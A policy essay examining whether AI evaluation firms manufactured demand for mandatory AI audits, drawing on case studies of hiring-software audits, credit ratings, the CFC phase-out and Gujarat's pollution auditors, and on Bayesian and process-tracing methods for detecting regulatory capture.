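Newsom's expert group, whose advice the Assembly committee followed on SB 53, was not set up to sell audits, and it published its report a year before the break-in. Although he had vetoed mandatory audits, Newsom asked another group in 2026 to advise him on whether developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. However, experts who advise on a policy can gain influence from its adoption.

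Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. Most of them have no leading AI developer, so they would bear little of the cost of a mandate, which makes it easier to support. An accident with an American model could still hurt them. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries could join California to press companies to follow the statement's guidelines. His proposal suggests that these governments want influence over companies they can't easily regulate alone.

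The statement is weaker evidence of demand for private auditors, because a government institute such as AISI could also provide independent evaluations. Evaluators were also courting diplomats around the same time. In September, a new evaluation group gathered United Nations officials in New York for its launch. The countries may have wanted evaluations anyway, but they had probably heard the evaluators' case.

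American legislators of both parties responded to the incidents, often with proposals that would give evaluators little work. Republicans and Democrats introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or restrict their models. Ted Lieu, one of its Democratic authors, cited the recent attacks when he called on Congress to pass it within the year, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Lieu also asked for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, so he evidently sees the two bills as compatible.

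More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party group on AI safety. Lau and colleagues report that it will help write bills and assess the causes of incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and government. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for compulsory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. These proposals suggest that the incidents created broad demand for information and control. Auditors could help provide both, but so could government inspectors, courts or better monitoring by developers.

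### Did companies' warnings create these beliefs?

Someone who suspects that the industry created the demand for regulation could object that the experts, diplomats and voters got their beliefs from AI companies. Altman warned the Senate about powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic's founders have often described the technology as dangerous. People who have heard such warnings for years may interpret every accident as the start of a catastrophe. Even an official with no commercial interest in AI could then spread a message that began with a company that stood to gain from it.

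Industry has some influence on the demand that comes from incidents and public opinion. One of the two main influences on Congress that Wiblin identifies is a warning from Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, although Coxon was resigning and wasn't speaking for the company. Developers also publish most of the information about incidents, and they present it in ways that suit them. In its statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI emphasised its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to them. Anthropic pointed out that its newest model was the one that had stopped its own attack, but cautioned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

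But the companies didn't invent the attacks. Hugging Face detected one of them without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI's report on the alerts it missed reflected poorly on the company. The testing industry also has no single message about catastrophe. Lahav puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 "very close to zero", although greater fear might bring Irregular more work.

In June 2026 OpenAI was backing voluntary tests, while Illinois was about to require audits and most Californians in the Carnegie survey wanted mandatory testing. This suggests that the public had not simply adopted OpenAI's views. Anthropic did want binding rules, so its warnings could have had more influence on public support for them.

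The objection is strongest for the fear of extinction, which few voters could have formed from their own experience. It is weaker for demands to test AI for discrimination. California legislators proposed such tests in 2025, and people were calling for AI audits for that purpose before ChatGPT existed. The objection barely applies to opposition to data centres, which AI companies want to build.

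## What happened when interested firms backed earlier mandates?

Most AI safety mandates are too new to have results, but governments have required audits and safety limits in other fields for decades, and researchers have sometimes measured what happened. The five cases here were chosen for contrast, so they show what interested firms have done with a mandate but not how often mandates with such backing turn out well.

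### New York's audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score job applicants, and the software can discriminate. O'Brien's *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools* (2021) reports that Amazon dropped a résumé-scanning tool after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs. Pymetrics, a New York start-up that assessed applicants with computer games, lobbied for a city law that would require yearly bias audits. It already published its own audits, so the law would cost it little but burden vendors that had never been audited. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, said that any vendor that wanted clients in New York would need an audit, wherever it was based, according to HR Brew's *NYC passes new legislation targeting bias in automated hiring software* (2021). HireVue, whose own audit had drawn criticism, also welcomed the bill.

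Other people wanted the law for different reasons. Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored it, said the city had to prevent unjust hiring. CBS News reported that a dozen groups, including the AI Now Institute and the New York Civil Liberties Union, asked for a tougher version that would cover more tools, raise the penalties and let rejected applicants sue. In Wired's *New York City Proposes Regulating Algorithms Used in Hiring* (2021), a vendor's chief, evidently Polli, conceded that the audit requirement could be tougher but thought it better to pass something. So pymetrics and the civil rights groups agreed about the problem but not about how strict the law should be, roughly as Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists would. The council passed the bill 38 to 4 in November 2021, as Local Law 144.

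The lobbying continued while city officials wrote the detailed rules, and disagreement over how the law would work helped delay it, according to Vice's *Business lobby tries to weaken law regulating bias in hiring algorithms*. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on 46 public comments on the last draft and interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. Vendors asked for narrower definitions. One hiring platform wanted companies' own staff to do the audits, while audit firms wanted independent auditors. Civil society groups wanted to delete a clause that limited the law to software that would "substantially assist" or replace human judgement, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The final rules required independent auditors and kept the clause, so audit firms and vendors each got something they had asked for.

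Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission an audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it would let an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 after publishing the figure, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

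Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if software plays a large enough part in hiring. Each employer decides that for itself, and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Keeping an audit private can be cheaper than publishing it, since a rejected applicant could use a bad ratio in a lawsuit.

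The published audits were often poor. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 that they could find by November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The samples differ, and the first figure is a share of audits while the second is a share of ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 3% chance of being below 0.8, the audit has a 46% chance of containing at least one.

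More seriously, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, where all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the share would be 28%. A few audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats people.

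The city did little to catch any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report in which the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City officials found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' audits, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper, a law firm, suggests that employers have lawyers review their audits, so an audit mandate can create work for lawyers as well as auditors.

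Nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Its commercial supporters would have gained more from a law that forced more companies to get audits, because Pymetrics's competitors would have had to comply and auditors would have had more clients. The employers and vendors who wanted to avoid audits seem to have had more influence on the details, although an understaffed or careless city department could have produced much the same result without any lobbying.

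### Workday's model bill

Workday's software helps employers manage staff and hiring. A policy manager at the company told state legislators that its platform handled nearly one in four American job applications (Laufer, 2024). Workday therefore had a lot to lose from strict rules on hiring software. A job applicant, Derek Mobley, was already suing the company, alleging that its software had discriminated against him because he was Black, disabled and over 40. Workday says the lawsuit has no merit.

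Workday gave states a template for bills that relied on companies to assess the impact of their own tools. The Record found one line of the template, with slight changes, in bills in at least six states. That line would limit the rules to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision. Critics objected that without independent audits, no company would admit to using a tool that way.

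Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, its software picks 100 people to interview, and a manager hires five of them. The software has rejected 900 people, but the employer could say that the manager made the decision. The vendor could say that it designed and marketed the tool only to help managers decide. Both statements could be true, and the bill might not cover the tool.

Workday's slides for legislators list fairness, human oversight and record keeping among the company's existing practices. Like pymetrics, Workday backed something close to what it already did. The two companies faced the same problem in the same industry, but pymetrics wanted outside audits and Workday preferred internal assessments. This suggests that a company's interest may affect which policy it proposes more than whether it acknowledges a problem.

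A reasonable argument for internal assessments is that a company already has the data on its own tool, whereas auditors in New York had trouble getting data from vendors who worried about trade secrets. But applicants and regulators cannot tell whether an internal assessment was careful or biased in the company's favor. Nobody seems to have measured how a law based on Workday's template affects applicants, so the case is evidence only about the company's influence on the wording of bills.

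### Credit ratings

Most bond investors can't work out for themselves how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody started rating railway bonds in 1909, and investors paid for the ratings by buying his manuals. Rating agencies would gain from any rule that made ratings necessary, but they don't seem to have led a campaign for one. Regulators needed a simple measure of risk and used one that already existed. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated speculative in the manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised. It recognised three at first (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch), and after some new entrants and mergers there were three again in 2000.

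In the early 1970s, the credit rating agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. The economist Lawrence White gives several possible reasons in a 2010 history of the agencies. For example, photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating manual without paying, and issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

The change in who paid seems to have affected the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

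The rating agencies' worst failure was on securities that banks made by bundling mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis of 2008, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 later lost it, and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies. Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, because ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better under the same arrangement. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so few mattered much to an agency, while a handful of banks produced most of the mortgage securities and could take a lot of business elsewhere. The agencies also had little experience with these securities and, like many other people, didn't expect house prices to fall across the whole country.

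More competition among credit rating agencies didn't improve their ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in a 2011 study that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. When issuers choose who rates them, a new competitor gives them another chance to find a generous agency.

The rules had also made the rating agencies hard to discipline. In 2010 Congress removed the agencies' protection from liability for ratings that issuers quoted in their sales documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required sales documents for many bonds backed by loans to include ratings, so new sales of those bonds nearly stopped. Within days, the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out. A licensed AI verifier could similarly threaten to stop work if Congress tried to remove the immunity that the FRONTIER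 Act would give it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used to put chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica each spring.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade and cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont's chairman still told senators on 4 March 1988 that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica, the company announced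 that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont stood to gain from a phase-out of CFCs. CFCs were cheap and earned it little, while substitutes would be expensive and few companies could make them. Customers wouldn't buy substitutes as long as CFCs were legal. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation to gain a commercial advantage. Edward Parson is more sceptical in his history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). The industry had no full set of substitutes ready in 1986, and Parson gives more weight to the science and to companies' expectation that governments would act anyway.

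The chairman's letter fits poorly with a purely commercial explanation, since a company that already expected to profit from a phase-out had no reason to argue against one. It also fits poorly with the idea that science persuaded DuPont in 1986. The company probably supported moderate limits because it expected some regulation and wanted one international rule instead of stricter American ones. The prospect of selling substitutes then made it easier to accept a full phase-out once the evidence of harm grew stronger.

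Whatever DuPont's motives were, the treaty worked. Governments tightened it several times, and the world has stopped producing nearly all of the chemicals it covers. A 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The main drawback was that some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well. DuPont's interest in selling new chemicals may have affected which substitutes the world adopted, but the old chemicals were damaging the ozone layer regardless of who sold the replacements.

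### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has many textile and chemical plants that pollute the air and water. After a court order in 1996, the state required plants with high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rule gave auditors steady work, though they hadn't campaigned for it. The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

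Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others as they were. Under the new system,

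- the experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund
- engineers went back to some plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors mostly reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked for plants under both systems, and they also reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference can't simply be due to the reform attracting more honest people.

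In response, the plants cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

This is the best evidence in the five cases, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the four changes were made together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without repeat measurements or better pay. The researchers and the regulator were also paying close attention, and a department like New York's might not have sustained that attention.

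### Interest, problem and result

| Case | Did the advocate have an interest? | Was the problem real? | Did the instrument work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Yes, pymetrics already had audits | Yes | Mostly not; its effect on discrimination is unknown |
| Workday's bills | Yes, they would regulate its own business | Yes | Unknown |
| Credit ratings | The agencies gained, but don't seem to have led the demand | Yes | Badly for mortgage securities, better for ordinary bonds |
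| CFC phase-out | Yes, though historians disagree about how much it mattered | Yes | Yes |
| Gujarat's audits | Auditors gained work, but a court was behind the rule | Yes | Not until the experiment changed who chose and paid them |

Knowing that an advocate had an interest would not have helped predict the outcomes in the last column. DuPont had as clear an interest as pymetrics, but the rule it came to support was far more effective. In Gujarat, audits of the same industry and the same pollution went from nearly worthless to useful when the auditors' incentives changed. A legislator who rejected every rule with commercial backing would have rejected the CFC phase-out. A real harm was not enough reason to support a rule either, because New York's audits were also aimed at one.

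Every problem in the table was real, so these cases can't show what happens when an industry invents or greatly exaggerates one. Such cases may be missing because those campaigns usually fail, or because people who study audits mostly choose fields where something has gone wrong.

The CFC treaty also differed from the other rules by limiting how much of a harmful substance countries could produce and consume, which officials could count in tonnes. The audit rules required a report, and a company could comply without reducing any harm. An interested firm has more room to influence an audit rule, because somebody has to decide who writes the report, what it covers and what a bad result means.

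### What carries over to AI evaluation

Under the main American proposals, developers would choose and pay their auditors, as issuers do with rating agencies and plants did in Gujarat. The market for AI audits would also have only a few very large clients, making it more like the market for rating mortgage securities than the one for rating ordinary bonds. Becker and Milbourn's result suggests that licensing more verifiers may not improve the audits, because developers could choose the most lenient one.

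Pooled funding for AI evaluators would copy part of the Gujarat experiment, but the rest may be harder. Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors. If one evaluator is good at testing hacking and another at testing biology, a random draw could send the wrong one. Developers would also have to let in evaluators they hadn't chosen, some of whom might have weak security or work for a rival. It might be more practical for a public body to choose from a short list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar plan by Al Franken, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities of the kind that had failed, but the final law only ordered a study.

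Determining who must comply was difficult in New York, but it is less of a problem with AI developers. Thousands of New York employers could decide privately that their software didn't count. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their revenue or computing power is easier to verify than the part that software plays in a manager's decision. A similar problem could arise in incident reporting, where developers, like New York's employers, would have some room to judge their own cases.

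The greatest difference is in measurement. An engineer in Gujarat could take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed unit or limit for catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a repeat test wouldn't show which was wrong, so nobody could pay them for accuracy.

Credit ratings can eventually be checked against defaults, but AI catastrophes are too rare to check safety evaluations the same way. Suppose an evaluator says that each of ten models has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, when the true chance is one in 100. There would still be a 37% chance of no disaster in ten years (0.99^100), so the tenfold error could go undetected.

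Even where measurement is possible, people have to agree on what auditors should measure and who counts as an auditor. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed on the second question. Some thought that anyone who advised a client on fixing its software was no longer independent, while others sold such advice alongside their audits, and two said that this wider work paid better. AI evaluators face the same choice. Goodfire, for example, will help OpenAI debug its models while also assessing them. Financial regulators settled part of this question by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and lawmakers could do the same for AI evaluators without waiting for better tests.

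A second auditor can recheck some parts of an AI audit, much like the chimney readings in Gujarat. These include whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who had access to a model's weights, and how long an alert went unanswered. A regulator could also plant a harmless violation in the logs and see whether the auditor found it. These checks would provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous, but they would catch a careless or dishonest auditor. They suit the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits much better than they suit an IVO's judgement of whether a safety plan is adequate.

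*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, divides the work along similar lines. It compares nine audit regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and finds that public bodies generally do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive. It recommends that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI and leave audits of companies' governance and security mainly to private firms under public oversight. The comparison also implies that public bodies would need a large staff, possibly hundreds of people in a jurisdiction as big as the United States. It describes how industries arrange audits but doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

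Public auditors can miss problems too. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that for years the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Outside researchers were the first to expose unequal accuracy in commercial products. When the government did test for it, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The outside researchers had no contract with the vendors and no mandate, but unlike evaluators of an unreleased AI model, they could test products already on sale.

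## How can industry-made demand be told from demand driven by real problems?

People who dismiss a warning because the speaker would gain from a rule commit the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes for CFCs didn't make CFCs less harmful. Apollo wanted deeper access to OpenAI, but anyone can check its argument about when tests should happen.

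Legislators often can't check a claim themselves. If an evaluator tells them that the latest models could help someone build a weapon, they have to rely partly on its word. They should give the claim less weight if the evaluator would probably have said much the same about harmless models.

### How much weight to give an advocate's word

Suppose a legislator thinks a problem is as likely to be real as not. A body that would earn money from a mandate then calls for one. It would do this with probability 0.95 if the problem were real, and with probability 0.80 if it weren't, because it would like the work either way. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the problem is real:

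(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

We can get the same answer by counting. Out of 200 supposed problems, half of them real, the body would call for a mandate on 95 of the real ones and 80 of the others. So 95 of its 175 calls, or 54%, would be about real problems. A call would therefore raise the legislator's estimate that a problem is real only slightly, from 50% to 54%.

Now suppose the support comes from a body that would bear the cost, such as a developer with nothing to gain from the mandate. It would support the mandate with probability 0.40 if the problem were real and 0.10 if it weren't. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.80 that the problem is real. The table also shows what the legislator should believe if either body stays silent. All the numbers are invented.

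| What the legislator observes | Probability if the problem is real | Probability if it isn't | Belief that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body that would profit calls for a mandate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| The body that would profit doesn't call for one | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The body that would pay supports a mandate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The body that would pay doesn't support one | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

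An evaluator's decision not to call for a rule can therefore be more informative than its support for one. In 2023 ARC suggested compulsory tests only for models far beyond those of the time, which was some reason to think the existing models weren't very dangerous. But a developer's opposition is weak evidence that a problem isn't real, because the developer would probably oppose a costly rule anyway.

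A developer's support for a mandate is weaker evidence of a real problem if the bill also benefits the developer. Suppose the bill also overrides state laws, so that the developer would support it with probability 0.60 if the problem were real and 0.45 if it weren't. Its support then raises the legislator's belief that the problem is real only to 0.57. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audits while the bill still included restrictions on state laws, so its support may have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

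These calculations are about whether a problem is real. A legislator could be certain that it is without knowing whether anyone would have asked for a mandate without the evaluators' efforts. Establishing what caused the demand requires evidence of what people did and when.

### What it takes to show capture

An industry can also turn a rule to its own ends after other people have created the demand for it, as companies did with California's privacy law. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving that this has happened. Someone who alleges capture should

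- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss write mainly about regulated companies, but they accept that other groups, such as unions or activists, can capture a rule. We can therefore apply their standard to evaluators as well as developers.

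An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove that the industry created the demand for it, because the gain may be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that regulation always redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. In 1992 another economist, W. Kip Viscusi, noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they complied with it, and he presumed that they liked the way it kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have survived because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change. Similarly, Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required little that the company didn't already do, doesn't show that it wanted to burden its rivals.

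A motive isn't enough to show that industry created the demand, either. Carpenter and Moss compare a motive to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police should take an interest in the son, but the argument isn't enough to convict him.

Even a frank document may be weaker evidence than it seems. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he thought the railways could make good use of the commission that regulated them. The letter shows only what one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

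The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verifiers meets part of the standard. One claim about the public interest is that a cap on damages would serve the public better than immunity. Others could rebut this, perhaps by showing that nobody would insure verifiers even with a cap. If the claim is right, the clause favours verifiers over the public interest. But the third part of the standard is missing, because there is no good evidence that verifiers or their supporters asked for the clause.

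The evidence of industry action on preemption is better. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when companies weaken regulation instead of acquiring it, and they treat federal preemption as one way this can happen. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. In 2025 AI companies lobbied Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and a year later a draft federal bill would have displaced some state laws without replacing them. This looks like a plausible attempt at corrosive capture, but we don't know who asked for the preemption clause, the sponsors narrowed it within weeks, and Congress has not passed it.

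Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that decided which airlines could enter the market. Even there, they find no conclusive proof that the airlines' actions caused the board's decisions.

A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about the public interest. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars usually define capture in terms of what policy ought to do, and that they have not found an objective way to identify it. The immunity clause might seem wise to someone who cares most about getting verifiers to take part and scandalous to someone who cares most about victims. Making critics state their view of the public interest doesn't settle such a disagreement, but it does show what the disagreement is about. ProMarket adds that we lack both measures of capture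 and qualified people who could apply them without bias.

Proof of capture wouldn't always be a reason to scrap a rule. Suppose an audit mandate would bring the public net benefits of $100 million a year, but evaluators' lobbying reduces this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public would still be better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying turned the benefit into a loss of $10 million, the capture would be strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it completely. In the conclusion to their book, they write that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional.

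### Tracing a clause to its source

Political scientists use process tracing to work out what caused a single event, such as the passage of a law. They list the steps that must have happened if an explanation is correct, then look for evidence of each. An explanation has to pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible, so missing evidence can refute it. In a *smoking-gun test*, finding the evidence nearly proves the explanation, but not finding it proves little.

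Suppose we think there is an even chance that an evaluator was behind a clause in a bill. If it was, we would almost certainly find that it had been in touch with the drafters before the clause appeared (probability 0.95). But drafters consult many people, so we might well find this even if it wasn't (0.60). We could instead look for a dated document in which the evaluator proposed the same unusual wording. Few organisations publish such documents, so we would rarely find one even if the evaluator was behind the clause (0.20), but we would hardly ever find one if it wasn't (0.01).

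| Evidence | Type of test | Belief if we find it | Belief if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contact with the drafters | Hoop | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| A dated proposal with the same unusual wording | Smoking gun | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The idea that the Hugging Face break-in caused Illinois to require audits fails a hoop test, because the law came first. A line from Workday's template appeared almost unchanged in several state bills, which is close to smoking-gun evidence that the company influenced them. The claim that Fathom influenced the FRONTIER Act passes a hoop test, because Fathom's chief executive says it helped draft language for the act. To attribute a particular clause to Fathom, we would need earlier drafts or correspondence with the sponsors.

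A legislator who already wants audits may ask an expert to help write a workable rule, so helping to write a clause doesn't prove that the expert created the demand for it. To show that, we would need evidence that the legislator had no such plan before they spoke. Senator Wiener, for example, approached CAIS before SB 1047, which suggests that he already had some interest in a law.

### How health economists separate inducement from need

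Process tracing suits a single law, but health economists have spent decades studying whether a whole profession creates demand for its own services. If a town has more doctors and more operations than its neighbours, the doctors may have talked patients into surgery, or they may have moved there because people were ill. Economists have tried to separate these two explanations by finding situations in which doctors' incentives changed but patients' needs did not.

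In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1996) examined whether obstetricians performed more caesareans as American birth rates fell in the 1970s and early 1980s. Fewer births meant less income for obstetricians, who might make up some of the loss by persuading more patients to have caesareans, which usually paid more than vaginal deliveries. Gruber and Owings found that a 10% fall in fertility went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean. Fewer births don't by themselves make each birth more dangerous, so the rise looks like demand induced by doctors.

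But falling fertility might have changed what mothers wanted. Ma, Norton and Lee (2011), in *Mind the information gap*, point out that parents who expect fewer children may value each birth more and ask for a caesarean themselves. Both this explanation and doctor-induced demand predict more caesareans when fertility falls. To separate them, Ma and colleagues studied more than two million births in Taiwan between 1996 and 2004, when fertility was falling and a caesarean paid nearly twice as much as a vaginal delivery. They used the birth rate as a proxy for changes in mothers' preferences and the number of obstetricians per 100 births as a proxy for pressure on doctors' incomes. If doctors were inducing demand, this pressure should have had the most effect on women who knew little about medicine.

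It did not lead to more caesareans for those women. Obstetricians may instead have made up for lost income with more hospital stays to delay early labour, a treatment of uncertain benefit, but these stays increased regardless of how much the women knew. The results therefore only partly support the theory that doctors exploit patients' ignorance. Later American figures also complicate the theory. Fertility and caesarean rates fell together between 1989 and 1996, perhaps because new insurance arrangements had reduced the reward for operating.

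Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared patients with different levels of medical knowledge, using first births in California between 1996 and 2005. In most hospitals, mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate 2.14 percentage points (about 7%) lower than otherwise similar mothers from families with at least one college graduate. The whole difference came from caesareans performed after labour had begun, when patients can hardly get a second opinion.

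Johnson and Rehavi then looked at hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that paid nearly all of its doctors a salary. Neither the doctors nor the hospital gained financially from an extra caesarean there. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate almost five percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, but the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both. So money seems to have affected the treatment of patients who relied on their obstetrician's advice, but not of patients who could judge it.

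Doctors may differ from other mothers in health, wealth or attitude to surgery, but those differences should matter in both types of hospital. Data from Texas also suggest that knowledge is the explanation. Doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about four percentage points below that of mothers who weren't doctors, while the gap for doctors in other specialties was only about one point. In California, outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer infections and serious tears, so they don't seem to have missed operations they needed. The main weakness is that mothers weren't randomly assigned to hospitals, and only 520 of the births in the HMO's hospitals were to doctors.

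Either test would be harder to run on AI evaluators. The first requires their income to change while the risk stays the same. If METR had been promoting tests for money, it should have become less eager for them after raising $71 million. But it announced the money a month after the break-in, so either could have caused a change in its position.

The second test requires customers who know as much as the evaluators. AISI's staff can test models themselves and earn no fees from developers. If they recommended as much outside testing as private evaluators did, fees probably wouldn't explain the private evaluators' advice. Developers know most about their models, but they are a less useful comparison because they don't bear all of the harm from an accident and so might buy too little testing.

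Trends that happen to coincide can also mislead. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* uses the same data to repeat a 1999 study of doctors' fees by Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, and finds that coincident trends explain much of the apparent effect of fees on caesareans. Between 2023 and 2026, AI models became more capable, evaluators raised more money, and legislators proposed more audits. We would expect all three whether evaluators or the risks created the demand for audits. Comparing states would help more than comparing trends over time, particularly if evaluators had lobbied in some states but not in others with similar politics.

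### Tests for AI rules

The simplest question these methods suggest about any proposed AI rule is when people started asking for it. Evaluators can't have created demand that existed before they did, and an incident can't have caused a bill that came first. The calls for compulsory audits in the 2022 survey, for example, came before most of today's frontier evaluators existed. The order of events is better at ruling out causes than at proving them. Fathom published its licensing scheme in June 2025, a year before the first federal draft that used it, but the sponsors might have found a similar scheme in Hadfield's earlier work.

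Support for a rule is better evidence that the demand is driven by real problems when it goes against the supporter's own interest. To judge whether developers that back audits are doing this, we have to account for whatever they get in return. A developer's support for Illinois's law, which offers it no obvious legal protection, would therefore be better evidence than support for a federal bill that also limits what states can do. Endorsing a bill that is certain to pass is weaker evidence, because the developer gives up little by doing so.

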